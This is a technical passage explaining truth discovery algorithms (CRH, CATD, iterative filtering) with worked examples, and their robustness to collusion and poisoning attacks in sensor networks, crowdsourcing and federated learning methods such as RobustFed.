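For categorical data, the loss is 0 if the report equals the estimated truth and 1 otherwise. The sum is then the total weight of the sources that disagree with x(o). This is smallest when x(o) is the answer whose sources have the most total weight, so the truth step is a weighted vote.

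For numerical values with squared error, d = (x − v)². The derivative of the sum with respect to x(o) is 2 Σ w(s) · (x(o) − v(s,o)), which is zero when x(o) is the weighted mean, Σ w(s)·v(s,o) / Σ w(s).

For numbers with absolute error, d = |x − v|. Raising x(o) slightly moves it away from every report below it and toward every report above it. The weighted sum therefore changes at a rate equal to the weight below minus the weight above, and it is lowest at the weighted median, where half the weight lies on each side.

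With squared error, a report ten times as far from the consensus adds a hundred times as much to the loss, so outliers strongly affect the mean. Li and colleagues compared the two losses in simulations with five sources. When the noise was mild, the weighted mean had a normalised error of 0.153 and the weighted median 0.194. When two of the sources were very noisy, the median did better, with an error of 0.205 compared with 0.303 for the mean.

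For categorical data, the truth step can also give each answer a probability instead of choosing one answer. If each answer is represented by a vector with a single 1, minimizing the weighted squared error gives the weighted mean of these vectors, and its entries are the probabilities. For example, if a source with weight 0.67 reports Washington, DC, and two sources with weights 0.41 and 0.01 report New York, the probability of DC is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.41 + 0.01), or about 0.61.

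Adding losses from different kinds of data requires a common scale. Otherwise a property with large numbers, such as the number of shares traded, would almost entirely determine the weights. Li and colleagues divide each numerical loss by the standard deviation of the reports on that value, and then rescale the losses for each property to the same range.

### One pass through the height table

The table of heights that Tahmasebian and colleagues use comes from the original CRH paper, where the five tasks are the heights of five people in metres. It is small enough to follow one pass by hand, starting from the median of each row and using squared error:

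| Person | Starting median | Worker 1's loss | Worker 2's loss | Worker 3's loss | New estimate | Plain mean | Correct height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 1.711 | 1.773 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0529 | 1.616 | 1.693 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0049 | 1.731 | 1.703 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0169 | 1.711 | 1.757 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0169 | 1.716 | 1.760 | 1.73 |
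| Total | | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.1240 | | | |

The three losses add up to 0.1254, so the weights are

- Worker 1: −ln(0.0004/0.1254) = 5.75
- Worker 2: −ln(0.0010/0.1254) = 4.83
- Worker 3: −ln(0.1240/0.1254) = 0.01

The truth step then gives the first person a height of

(5.75 × 1.72 + 4.83 × 1.70 + 0.01 × 1.90) / (5.75 + 4.83 + 0.01) = 1.711

Worker 3 now has about 0.1% of the total weight. The absolute errors for the five people add up to 0.048 metres, compared with 0.25 for the plain means. Most of that improvement comes from starting at the plain medians, whose errors add up to only 0.05. The weights contribute more if the loop starts from the means, in which case the estimate of the first height falls from 1.773 to 1.731 on the first pass and to 1.712 on the second.

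With further passes using squared error, the weights of Workers 1 and 2 both settle near 6, so the method does not single out Worker 1. The estimates end up about halfway between the two workers' answers, at 1.710 for the first person.

The weighted median behaves differently because it returns the report of any source with more than half the weight. Worker 1 has 54 per cent after the first weight step, so the weighted median is Worker 1's answer for all five people. Worker 1's loss then falls to zero, the formula gives Worker 1 an infinite weight, and no later pass can change the result. The same happens with a weighted vote when one source has more than half the weight.

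This explains why the PM estimates match Worker 1's answers exactly. In the original paper, where the table also lists each person's city, CRH ends with Source 1's answer on all ten entries. It correctly identifies both cities that a majority vote gets wrong. For one of them, all three sources differ, and for the other, Sources 2 and 3 share a wrong answer. The paper gives the final weights as 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01, but the formula cannot produce these when Source 1's loss is zero.

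### Total deviation times entropy

Substituting the optimal weights back into the objective removes them and leaves a function of the estimated truths alone. Let T be the total loss and f(s) = L(s)/T the share of it that belongs to source s. Since w(s) = −ln f(s),

Σ w(s) · L(s) = −T · Σ f(s) · ln f(s) = T · H

H is the entropy of the shares. It is zero when one source accounts for all the deviation, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of sources, when all sources deviate equally. Ding and Xu (2020), in *Learning the Truth Vector in High Dimensions*, call the product T · H the entropy-based geometric variance and prove that minimising it is equivalent to the original problem with squared error. For the height table it takes these values:

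| Estimated truths | Total squared deviation T | Entropy H | T · H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain means | 0.0911 | 0.869 | 0.0791 |
| Medians | 0.1254 | 0.068 | 0.0085 |
| Weighted means after one pass | 0.1352 | 0.036 | 0.0049 |
| Worker 1's answers | 0.1286 | 0.060 | 0.0077 |
| Worker 3's answers | 0.2718 | 0.691 | 0.1878 |

The plain means minimise the total squared deviation, and all three workers contribute substantially to it. After one pass, the total is 48 per cent higher, but the objective is much lower because Worker 3 accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total.

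Ding and Xu offer entropy as a justification for the constraint on the weights, which the CRH paper had supported mainly by its results. They argue that a low-entropy solution retains more information from the input. More concretely, CRH can be read as choosing estimated truths for which a few sources account for most of the disagreement. This suits data in which most sources are roughly right and a few are far off. Collusion is a threat to CRH because the entropy is just as low when the source that stands apart is the accurate one.

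Although each step of the loop solves a convex problem, the combined function is not convex. For example, if two thermometers read 20 and 22 degrees and the estimated truth is 20, the second thermometer accounts for all the deviation, so the entropy and the objective are both zero. The same holds at 22. At 21, the total squared deviation is 2 and the entropy is ln 2, so the objective is 1.39. A convex function cannot rise between two minima.

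### What coordinate descent guarantees

Each step minimizes the objective exactly over one group of variables while the other stays fixed, so neither step can increase it. The objective also can't fall below zero, so its values must converge. In the height example, the objective is 0.0085 at the medians with their optimal weights, 0.0052 after the truth step and 0.0049 after the next weight step.

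For squared losses, Li and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges to a stationary point, where the objective is flat to a first approximation. Such a point need not be a minimum. If the loop starts at 21 degrees in the thermometer example, both sources have the same loss and the same weight, so the truth step returns 21 again and the loop stays at the highest point between the two minima. If it starts at 20.9, the next estimates are 20.72, 20.32 and 20.02, and it converges to the first thermometer's reading. A start at 21.1 leads to 22 in the same way. Starting a tenth of a degree away from 21 is therefore enough to give one thermometer practically all the weight, even though the data favor neither.

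An infinite weight can also leave the loop stuck at its starting point. If the loop starts from Worker 1's answers in the height table, it never changes them, even though their objective is 0.0077 and one pass from the medians reaches 0.0049.

The proof does not cover the version used in the experiments. Absolute error has no derivative where the estimated truth equals a report, and more than one value can minimise it. Because the weights are computed by dividing by the largest loss, they also no longer solve the constrained problem, so the objective is not guaranteed to fall at every weight step. On weather data, however, Li and colleagues found that the objective dropped quickly over about five passes and then levelled off. They recommend starting from a vote or an average.

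### Approximating the global optimum

*Finding Global Optimum for Truth Discovery* (Ding, Gao and Xu, 2016) gave the first algorithm with a guarantee on how close its objective comes to the minimum. For any chosen ε between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a solution whose objective is at most 1 + ε times the minimum (a (1 + ε)-approximation). Ding and Xu's 2020 paper is the full journal version.

A simple method guarantees an objective at most twice the minimum. It takes each source's complete set of answers in turn as the estimated truths, calculates the objective, and keeps the set with the lowest value. With the weights fixed at their optimal values, the average objective over these candidates, taken in proportion to the weights, is exactly twice the minimum, because the optimal truths are the weighted mean of the reports. At least one candidate must do as well as the average, and recomputing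 the weights for that candidate cannot raise its objective. In the height table, Worker 1's answers have the lowest objective of the three candidates, about 1.6 times the value that coordinate descent reaches. The method's running time grows with the square of the number of sources.

Getting closer than a factor of 2 to the optimum requires a more complex algorithm. If some source lies very near the optimum, its answers are a (1 + ε)-approximation. Otherwise no source has an extremely high weight, and Ding and Xu show that the sources fall into a small number of groups with nearly equal weights. Within a group, the weighted mean is close to the plain mean, which the algorithm can estimate from a random sample without knowing the weights. The optimum is a weighted average of the group means, so the algorithm searches a grid of points between them and keeps the best one.

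One run succeeds with a probability of at least about 9/16. For a fixed ε, its time is nearly proportional to the size of the data, provided that the spread ratio (the largest distance between two sources divided by the smallest) is not much more than the square root of the number of sources. The result is mainly theoretical because the constant factor is very large. The bound on the number of grid points is 2 raised to a power proportional to 1/ε⁸, and 1/ε⁸ is already 100 million at ε = 0.1.

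The spread ratio is also a problem when two sources nearly agree, because the smallest distance is then close to zero. In *Faster Algorithm for Truth Discovery via Range Cover*, Huang, Ding and Xu removed the dependence on this ratio. The optimum is easier to find if one knows which source is nearest to it and how far away that source is, so their algorithm guesses both. It keeps the number of guesses small by using a data structure that treats tight clusters of sources as single points. For n sources and d objects, the algorithm takes time of order d·n²·(log n + log d), whatever the spread. *Approximating Global Optimum for Probabilistic Truth Discovery* gives a polynomial-time approximation for a probabilistic version of the problem.

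A solution with a better objective value is not necessarily more accurate. In the thermometer example, 20 and 22 are both global optima, and at most one can be right. These algorithms remove the errors that come from stopping at a poor stationary point, but they can't correct an objective whose minimum lies far from the truth.

### Weather, stocks and flights

Li and colleagues tested CRH on three collections of web data, using the weighted vote for categories and the weighted median for numbers:

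| Data set | Sources | Coverage | Reports | Values with a known truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 9 | 20 US cities for over a month | 16,038 | 1,740 |
| Stocks | 55 | 1,000 stocks on working days in July 2011 | 11,748,734 | 29,198 |
| Flights | 38 | 1,200 flights over a month from December 2011 | 2,790,734 | 16,572 |

The weather data contained high and low temperatures and a description of the conditions. For stocks, the researchers treated trading volume, shares outstanding and market capitalisation as numbers and the other 13 properties as categories. For flights, they treated times as numbers and gates as categories. None of the methods used the known truths, which served only to measure errors.

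The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for categorical data. For numerical data, it gives the average distance from the truth, scaled by how much the reports on each value varied. Lower is better for both measures.

| Measure | CRH | Vote or median | TruthFinder | Best method other than CRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather conditions, % wrong | 37.6 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 45.9 (TruthFinder) |
| Stock categories, % wrong | 7.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 7.3 (2-Estimates and AccuSim) |
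| Flight gates, % wrong | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 8.6 (vote) |
| Temperatures, distance | 4.69 | 4.99 | 5.13 | 4.78 (mean) |
| Stock numbers, distance | 2.64 | 3.93 | 2.71 | 2.71 (TruthFinder) |
| Flight times, distance | 4.86 | 7.85 | 8.14 | 5.86 (PooledInvestment) |

CRH had the lowest error on all six measures, but the margins varied widely. On weather conditions it made 218 mistakes in 580 cases, compared with 266 for TruthFinder. In 4,971 flight gate cases it made only 13 fewer mistakes than a plain vote. Its temperatures were only 2 per cent closer to the truth than the plain mean. Its largest gain on numerical data was for flight times, where its error was 17 per cent below that of the next best method.

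The nine weather sources came from only three websites. The researchers counted each site's forecasts from three days as three sources, and these probably share many of their errors. The weather result is therefore weaker evidence about independent sources than a result from nine unrelated websites would be.

Li and colleagues attribute CRH's gains to estimating one weight per source from both categorical and numerical data. Earlier methods could use the numbers only by treating each one as a separate label, which did not help them predict weather conditions. Five of the six methods tested this way did slightly worse with the numbers than without them, and TruthFinder's error rate barely changed, at 45.9 and 46.0 per cent. But Li and colleagues did not report results for CRH on one kind of data alone, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much of its advantage comes from combining the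 two.

Simulations also tested CRH on data where every correct value was known. The sources were eight noisy copies of each of two public tables of personal and banking records, with noise levels from very low to high. CRH recovered every categorical value in both tables, while voting got 10.3 and 23.1 per cent wrong. In a further test with one reliable copy and seven unreliable ones, CRH still recovered most of the categorical values. CRH could identify the reliable copy because the errors in the others were random and independent, which would not be true of colluding sources.

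*Conflicts to Harmony* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2016) presents a later version of CRH for data that arrive in batches. It uses the existing source weights to estimate the truths in each new batch, then adds the new losses to a running total that gradually discounts old ones. This takes one pass per batch instead of several over the full data. On the weather data, it cut the running time from 13.2 to 3.8 seconds, but the error on conditions rose from 37.6 to 40.0 per cent and the temperature estimates became slightly less accurate than a plain mean. Accuracy fell less on the stock data. The method depends on each source's reliability staying roughly constant from batch to batch.

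### CATD's correction for sources with few reports

CRH needs enough reports from a source to estimate its reliability. A source that reports on only one or two objects has a small total loss because it has few reports to add up, so the formula gives it a high weight. Li and colleagues suggest dividing each source's loss by its number of reports. That removes the advantage of reporting little, but a source with only one or two reports can still be close to the consensus by luck.

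Sources with few reports are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, examined the edit histories of biographical facts on Wikipedia, where 607,819 contributors had supplied about 1.4 million values, or 2.3 each on average. In similar data on city populations, when every contributor with less than 1 per cent as many reports as the largest contributor was removed, 21 per cent of the reports were lost and 12 per cent of the entries had none left. The average error also rose as more sources were removed.

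CATD (Confidence-Aware Truth Discovery) keeps the small sources but lowers their weights. It assumes that the errors of source s are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(s). If the weights add to 1, the variance of the weighted mean is Σ w(s)² · σ²(s), which is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ²(s). The variances are unknown, so CATD estimates them from the reports.

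The obvious estimate is the source's mean squared distance from the initial consensus, but with only a few reports this can be far too low. CATD therefore uses the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the variance. For a source with N reports, the sum of its squared errors divided by σ²(s) follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Let q(N) be the value below which this distribution falls 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is then the sum of squared errors divided by q(N), and the source weight is proportional to its reciprocal:

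w(s) ∝ q(N) / Σ(over objects o) (v(s,o) − x(o))²

For large N, q(N) is close to N and the weight is close to one over the mean squared error. For small N, it is far lower. The ratio q(N)/N is 0.81 for 200 reports, 0.32 for ten, 0.025 for two and only 0.001 for one. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with four sources:

| Source | Reports | Mean squared error | Upper limit on variance | Weight without correction | Weight in CATD |
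|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.484 | 0.939 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 3.69 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 3.95 | 0.484 | 0.029 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 118.49 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

Sources A and C have the same average error, so without the correction they would count equally. In CATD, C's weight is about one thirty-second of A's and slightly less than B's, even though B's average error is thirty times C's. This cautious rule discounts an accurate new source as heavily as a lucky one until more reports arrive.

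Li and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of numerical data. Besides the two from Wikipedia, they used 740 estimates of the lengths of 129 hallway segments, which an app had calculated from the step counts of 247 smartphone users. The table gives the mean absolute error:

| Data set | Mean | Median | GTM | CRH | CATD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 10,369 | 10,242 | 1,499 | 1,425 | 1,203 |
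| Biographies | 253.4 | 244.0 | 228.2 | 244.2 | 211.5 |
| Hallway lengths | 1.79 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

CATD had the lowest error on all three data sets. Its error was about 16 per cent below CRH's on city populations and hallways. On biographies, it was about 7 per cent below that of GTM, a probabilistic truth discovery method for numbers. CRH did no better than the plain median on biographies, which fits the explanation that contributors gave too few reports for CRH to estimate their reliability.

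The chi-squared formula treats the initial consensus as the truth, so a bad consensus makes the confidence limits wrong as well. A source whose only report exactly matches the consensus has zero squared error, so the formula gives it infinite weight even though q(N) is tiny. CATD also assumes that errors average to zero, which Li and colleagues justify by their belief that no source makes errors on purpose.

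## Iterative filtering of sensor readings and the collusion attack on it

CATD assumes that nobody makes errors on purpose, which is hard to defend for online ratings, where sellers can praise themselves and criticize their competitors. Iterative filtering is a family of truth discovery methods that researchers developed for such ratings and later applied to sensor networks. It runs the same loop as CRH on numerical data, except that a source's weight is a decreasing function of its squared distance from the current estimate, often the reciprocal.

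### Reciprocal weights

Laureti, Moret and colleagues (2006), in *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, analysed an early version, in which every source s reports on the same M objects. The truth step is the weighted mean, and the weight step is

V(s) = (1/M) · Σ(over objects o) (v(s,o) − x(o))², w(s) = V(s)^(−β)

All sources start with equal weights, so the first estimate is the plain average. When β is 1, a source's weight is the reciprocal of its mean squared distance, and when β is 1/2, the weight is the reciprocal of the square root of that value.

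As with CATD, reciprocal weights are optimal if the true variances σ²(s) are known. Laureti and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the method must estimate the variances from the same reports. In their simulations, β = 1 still did better than β = 1/2 in almost every case.

Estimating the variances this way also biases them, because the method measures each source's distance from an estimate that the source itself helped to set. If the weights already have their ideal values and source s holds a share f(s) of the total, the formulas in the paper imply that the expected value of V(s) is σ²(s) · (1 − f(s)). The bias hardly matters for a source with 1 per cent of the weight, whose variance appears 1 per cent too low, but a source with half the weight appears to have half its real variance, so the next weight step increases its weight further. Laureti and colleagues derive a correction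 that works well when there are many sources.

They also studied a single cheater who rates every object honestly except one, which the cheater overrates by an amount Δ. In a plain average, the cheater's effect grows in proportion to Δ. With reciprocal weights, a larger Δ also raises the cheater's variance, which lowers the cheater's weight. If 100 equally accurate raters with a variance of 1 all rate 100 objects, then by their formula the cheater can raise the object's score by at most about 0.05, at Δ = 10. At Δ = 30 the gain falls to 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the plain average. With β = 1/2, the gain levels off near 0.10 instead of falling.

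### Affine weights and a unique solution

The reciprocal rule can have several solutions, and the starting point can decide which one the loop reaches. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, avoid this by making the weight fall along a straight line:

w(s) = c − d(s)

Here d(s) is the source's mean squared distance from the current estimate, and c is a constant large enough that no weight becomes negative. They prove that the loop then converges to a unique solution. Each pass moves the estimate to a higher value of the function Σ m(s) · (c − d(s))², where m(s) is the number of objects that s rated. This function has only one maximum in the range of possible ratings, so the loop cannot end anywhere else. The journal version, *Iterative Filtering in Reputation Systems* (2010), describes the convergence as linear, meaning that the error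 shrinks by a roughly constant factor on each pass.

The value of c determines how strongly the method discriminates between sources. If c is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the plain average. The smallest allowed c penalises outliers the most and can reduce the worst source's weight to zero.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren tested the method on 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They added 237 artificial raters, who made up a fifth of all raters. When the artificial raters answered at random, the films' scores changed by a total of 182 under the method and 259 under the plain average. When they gave every film except one favourite the lowest rating, the totals were 267 and 638.

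De Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledged that these attackers were naive. A cleverer group could earn trust with accurate ratings and then give false ratings to a few target items. They argued that such a group would have to outnumber the honest raters of those items, and that its coordination would make it easy to detect.

### An attack that needs only a few sensors

Colluders don't need a majority to defeat reciprocal weights, as Rezvani, Ignjatovic, Bertino and Jha showed for wireless sensor networks in *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015). In such a network, groups of cheap sensors send their readings to an aggregator node, which combines them. The sensors are often unattended, so an attacker can capture some and extract their cryptographic keys. The aggregator then can't distinguish false readings from genuine ones by checking who sent them.

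In the attack, some compromised sensors report values far from the truth, which skews the plain average. Another compromised sensor reports a value close to the skewed average. When the filter first computes weights, this sensor appears almost perfectly accurate, so the filter gives it nearly all the weight. The attacker must know how the aggregator combines the readings and be able to estimate what the honest sensors will report.

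Ten thermometers in a room at 20°C are enough to show the effect. Seven are honest and read 19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3. Two compromised ones report 30, and a third reports 22.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each thermometer repeats its reading at every instant. The plain average is 22.22, and the first weight step gives:

| Sensors | Reading | Squared distance from 22.22 | Share of the weight |
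|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest | 19.7 to 20.3 | 3.69 to 6.35 each | 0.06% together |
| Two far from the truth | 30 | 60.5 each | 0.001% together |
| One near the average | 22.2 | 0.0004 | 99.94% |

The next estimate is 22.199, and the loop then settles on 22.2, the reading of the third compromised sensor. Although 70 per cent of the sensors are honest, the filter is hardly more accurate than the plain average, and it ranks a compromised sensor as by far the most reliable. The third compromised sensor doesn't have to match the average exactly, since it would still have received over 99 per cent of the weight if it had reported 22.3.

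The attack depends on two features of the method. The method starts from a plain average, which a few extreme readings can move, and it uses reciprocal weights, which quadruple each time a sensor's distance from the estimate halves and so have no upper limit. Changing either feature defeats the attack in this example.

If the loop starts from the median, 20.15, and keeps the reciprocal weights, the third compromised sensor gets 0.03 per cent of the weight on the first pass. The estimate settles at 20.1, the reading of one honest thermometer, so the loop has again given all the weight to a single source, though this time a good one.

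If the loop instead keeps the plain-average start and uses affine weights with c = 100, the estimate moves from 22.22 to 21.20, then 20.80, and eventually 20.50. The two sensors that report 30 keep some influence, so the estimate stays half a degree too high. With c = 1,000 it stops at 22.13, so a solution that is guaranteed to be unique can still be inaccurate. From the same start, CRH's logarithmic weights give the third compromised sensor 33 per cent of the total weight on the first pass, and the estimate recovers to about 20.45.

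Honest sensors are at a further disadvantage because random noise keeps their readings some distance from the consensus, while a compromised sensor can follow the predicted average at every instant.

### A better starting estimate

Rezvani and his co-authors keep the loop but replace the plain average as its starting point. They estimate the sensors' errors from the differences between pairs of readings, in which the true value cancels out. If two sensors err independently, the variance of the difference between their readings is the sum of their variances. With three sensors, these sums are enough to find each variance. For example, if the differences have variances of 5 (sensors 1 and 2), 10 (1 and 3) and 13 (2 and 3), then sensor 1 has a variance of (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and the other two have variances of 4 and 9. The aggregator can therefore weight the sensors before it has any consensus,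 and a sensor gains no weight by reporting values close to the plain average.

They report that several existing iterative filtering algorithms were much more robust to collusion than simple averaging but still failed against the new attack. With the new starting estimate, the algorithms withstood the attack, became more accurate and converged faster. However, if two groups of sensors disagree by a constant amount, as in the thermometer example, the differences between their readings show the size of the gap but not which group is right.

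The same four researchers proposed a second remedy, which changes the weights used inside the loop, in *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (2014). A sensor's credibility depends on how likely each of the other sensors is to have produced the same readings, given that other sensor's estimated variance. The loop weights sensors by credibility, and the final estimate weights them by the reciprocal of their variances. In an example with temperature readings from five sensors, the most accurate sensor had a variance of 0.493 and the next had 0.913. Reciprocal weights would count the first 85 per cent more heavily than the second, but its credibility was only 22 per cent higher (0.335 against 0.275).

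That framework also tests whether each sensor's errors look normally distributed and removes sensors that fail. This is useful because the credibility formula can let one sensor dominate. If a sensor's estimated variance is close to zero, the formula assigns almost no probability to that sensor producing the other sensors' readings, which drives the credibility of all the others toward zero.

The iterative voting algorithm in *Rating through Voting* (2012) assesses credibility without comparing ratings to a provisional consensus on the final scores, so colluders have no such consensus to imitate. Ignjatovic and Bertino later worked with Malecki, Paik and colleagues to apply iterative filtering to federated learning in *Simeon* (2021).

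### Poisoned answers from crowd workers

Crowdsourcing platforms face the same threat when an attacker registers many workers. Before *RobustFed*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues compared eight methods on yes-or-no tasks (*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2020). The methods included majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model, CRH and LAA-S, a neural network that compresses the answers to each task into one label and then tries to reconstruct them from it. The two real data sets were the product pairs and tweets that Zheng and colleagues also used.

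In the simplest attack, malicious workers gave the wrong answer to every task. The accuracy of majority voting fell almost in proportion to the number of attackers. Dawid–Skene and CRH were more accurate while attackers were few, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up more than 40 to 50 per cent of the workers, because the methods then classed the attackers as the reliable group and reversed every answer.

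Dawid–Skene and LAA-S lost the least accuracy in this attack. Of the four methods that explicitly estimate each worker's reliability, CRH was the worst at recognising the attackers. Attackers did more damage to the more robust methods when they disguised themselves by answering some tasks correctly, but too many correct answers helped the system. Collecting more answers per task also helped the system, and the product data, with only three answers per task, were the more vulnerable of the two datasets.

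The ranking changed when attackers answered most tasks correctly and lied only about chosen targets. Dawid–Skene's overall accuracy stayed high and even rose as attackers joined, because most of their answers were right. But on the targeted tasks, Dawid–Skene and a related Bayesian method lost the most accuracy. In product matching, attackers targeted 20 per cent of the tasks, so they were right about 80 per cent of the time, while honest workers averaged 79 per cent. A single set of error rates per worker can't separate the two groups. LAA-S and a version of majority voting that penalises unreliable workers lost much less accuracy on the targeted tasks.

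Tahmasebian and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the method and of everyone else's answers, so they could choose the most damaging responses. Accuracy then fell to zero for every method at a much lower share of attackers, and LAA-S had only a slight advantage. The researchers doubt that attackers would often have this much information. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) studies attackers who do not know which method the platform uses.

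In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) optimised attacks against CRH and GTM for numerical answers. In one of their data sets, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10 per cent of workers malicious (four added accounts), the attack raised CRH's average estimation error to 93.69. The paper defines this error as a squared distance, so the typical shift would be a little under 10 points.

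Fang and colleagues propose two defences and report that both substantially reduced the errors. The first estimates each worker's influence on the result and removes suspicious workers before aggregation. The second splits the workers who answered an item into groups, takes the weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages.

Grouping limits the damage even when the weights are wrong. Suppose ten workers form five groups and two are malicious. Those two can corrupt at most two group averages, even if each gets all the weight in its group. The other three averages come only from honest answers, so the median must lie within the range of those three. The guarantee fails if a third group also contains a malicious worker.

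## RobustFed and TDFL, the first uses of truth discovery to weight federated clients

Two research groups applied truth discovery to federated learning. Tahmasebian and colleagues based RobustFed on CRH and released a first version in July 2021. *TDFL* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents one scheme for rounds with an honest majority of clients and another for rounds in which at least half are malicious.

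Each group describes its work as the first of its kind, but others were already working on similar ideas. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, January 2021) had weighted clients with inference methods from crowdsourcing, and *Simeon* used iterative filtering in the same year. RobustFed and TDFL seem to have been the first to bring CRH into federated learning. Later work includes FedTruth, which makes the client weights add up to 1, and *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024), which uses FedTruth's estimated truth to judge how much each client contributed.

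### How RobustFed combines updates

In each round of RobustFed, the server does the following:

1. It gives every client k a reliability r(k) of 1 and sets the estimated truth of each parameter to the median of the clients' values.
2. Truth step: it recomputes the estimated truth as the weighted mean, Σ r(k)·δ(k) / Σ r(k), where δ(k) is the client update.
3. Weight step: it sets r(k) to −ln(distance of client k / total distance of all clients), which is CRH's logarithmic weight.
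4. It repeats the two steps until the values settle, and then updates the model.

The pseudocode by Tahmasebian and colleagues loses the benefit of starting from the median, a sensible precaution that defeated the collusion attack on the thermometers. It runs the truth step first, while every reliability is still 1, so the plain mean replaces the median before the server has weighted any client. The server would have to run the weight step first to keep that benefit.

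The update to the model uses another formula:

new w = w + Σ r(k) · (n(k)/n) · δ(k)

This is FedAvg with each client's share of the data, n(k)/n, multiplied by its reliability.

### Gaps between the objective and the formulas

RobustFed's stated objective is to minimise Σ r(k) · d(x, δ(k)), where x is the estimated truth and d is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The point that minimises this sum is the weighted geometric median, not the weighted mean, which minimises the weighted sum of squared distances.

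Suppose three equally weighted clients send 0 for a parameter and a fourth sends 10. The distances from the mean, 2.5, to the four values add up to 15, while the distances from 0 add up to only 10. A truth step that moves from 0 to the mean therefore raises the objective, so the usual guarantee of coordinate descent, that no step can raise the objective, does not apply.

The 2022 conference version of RobustFed adds a different distance, the squared difference on each parameter divided by the standard deviation of the clients' values for that parameter. Tahmasebian and colleagues prove that the weighted mean is the right truth step for this distance. They also keep the Euclidean distance in the paper and refer to it when they explain their results.

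Ebron and colleagues point out a separate problem with the final formula. The reliabilities do not add up to 1 and have no upper limit, so they can magnify the updates. The constraint that RobustFed takes from CRH, Σ exp(−r(k)) = 1, implies that the average reliability of K clients is at least ln K. If the clients have equal amounts of data, their weights in the final formula therefore add up to at least 2.3 with ten clients and at least 4.6 with 100. This acts like a higher learning rate, and the effect grows with the number of clients. It did not prevent training in the published experiment, where RobustFed without any attack came within about two points of FedAvg.

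Ebron and colleagues also object that the formula applies the reliability from one round to the next round's updates, so an attacker could behave well in one round and attack in the next. This objection depends on how one reads the notation. Tahmasebian and colleagues number a client's update one higher than the model it started from, even in their formula for plain FedAvg, so the two numbers may refer to the same round. In half of their experiments, the server also drew a new set of ten clients from 100 each round, so most of them would have had no reliability from the previous round.

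Multiplying by the share of the data can also reward a client twice for having more data. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues show that if clients hold independent examples from one distribution, the variance of a client's update is inversely proportional to the size of its data set. A client with more data therefore tends to be closer to the consensus, which already raises its distance-based weight before RobustFed applies n(k). As with FedAvg, an attacker could gain influence by overstating n(k). Neither effect could appear in the experiments, because every client had the same amount of data.

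### Dropping outliers and using earlier rounds

RobustFed+ adds a filter after the loop finishes. The server computes the median and standard deviation of the reliabilities and drops every client whose reliability is more than one standard deviation from the median. It drops clients with high reliabilities as well as low ones because Tahmasebian and colleagues had found that label-flipping attackers received the highest.

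The filter works whenever the attackers form a minority with similar scores. If seven clients have one reliability score and three have another, the standard deviation is 0.46 times the gap between the two scores. The three are then more than two standard deviations from the median, whether they score high or low. Whenever the scores form two tight clusters of unequal size, the server drops the smaller one. RobustFed+ relies more on the assumption that most clients are honest and have similar scores than on distance from the consensus.

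It also discards honest clients when nobody attacks. If their reliabilities are roughly normally distributed, about a third fall outside the range. This does little harm when all clients have similar data, but with non-iid data the server would tend to discard the clients whose data are unusual.

RobustFed_t uses information from earlier rounds. When the same clients take part in every round, the server adds four statistics of each client's earlier parameters to the list of tasks: the number of large values, the number of small values, the median and the average. When the participants change, it adds only the median and the average. The effect of this history depends heavily on scaling. If the statistics were similar in size to the parameters, a few extra entries among hundreds of thousands would barely affect a client's total distance, but the counts can be far larger than any single parameter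 and could dominate the total.

Tahmasebian and colleagues report that RobustFed_t identified the malicious clients under every attack and gave them reliabilities close to zero. The printed weight formula cannot give three clients reliabilities near zero at once, because Σ exp(−r(k)) = 1 allows at most one. Three attackers who shared the whole loss equally would each get ln 3, or about 1.10. The researchers may have divided by the largest loss instead of the total, as in the CRH experiments, or rescaled the scores afterwards.

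### Ten clients, three of them malicious

The main experiment had ten clients, three of them malicious, with identically distributed data split equally among them. It used three sets of images in ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The attackers did one of three things:

- They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every parameter of the update, which is enormous compared with an ordinary update.
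- They flipped the labels of one class, all three making the same change.
- They added strong random noise to the pixels of their training images.

The table gives the accuracy of the final model in per cent:

| Data set | Attack | FedAvg | Median | Krum | RobustFed | RobustFed+ | RobustFed_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 10.0 | 55.01 | 57.24 | 44.64 | 59.66 | 54.67 |
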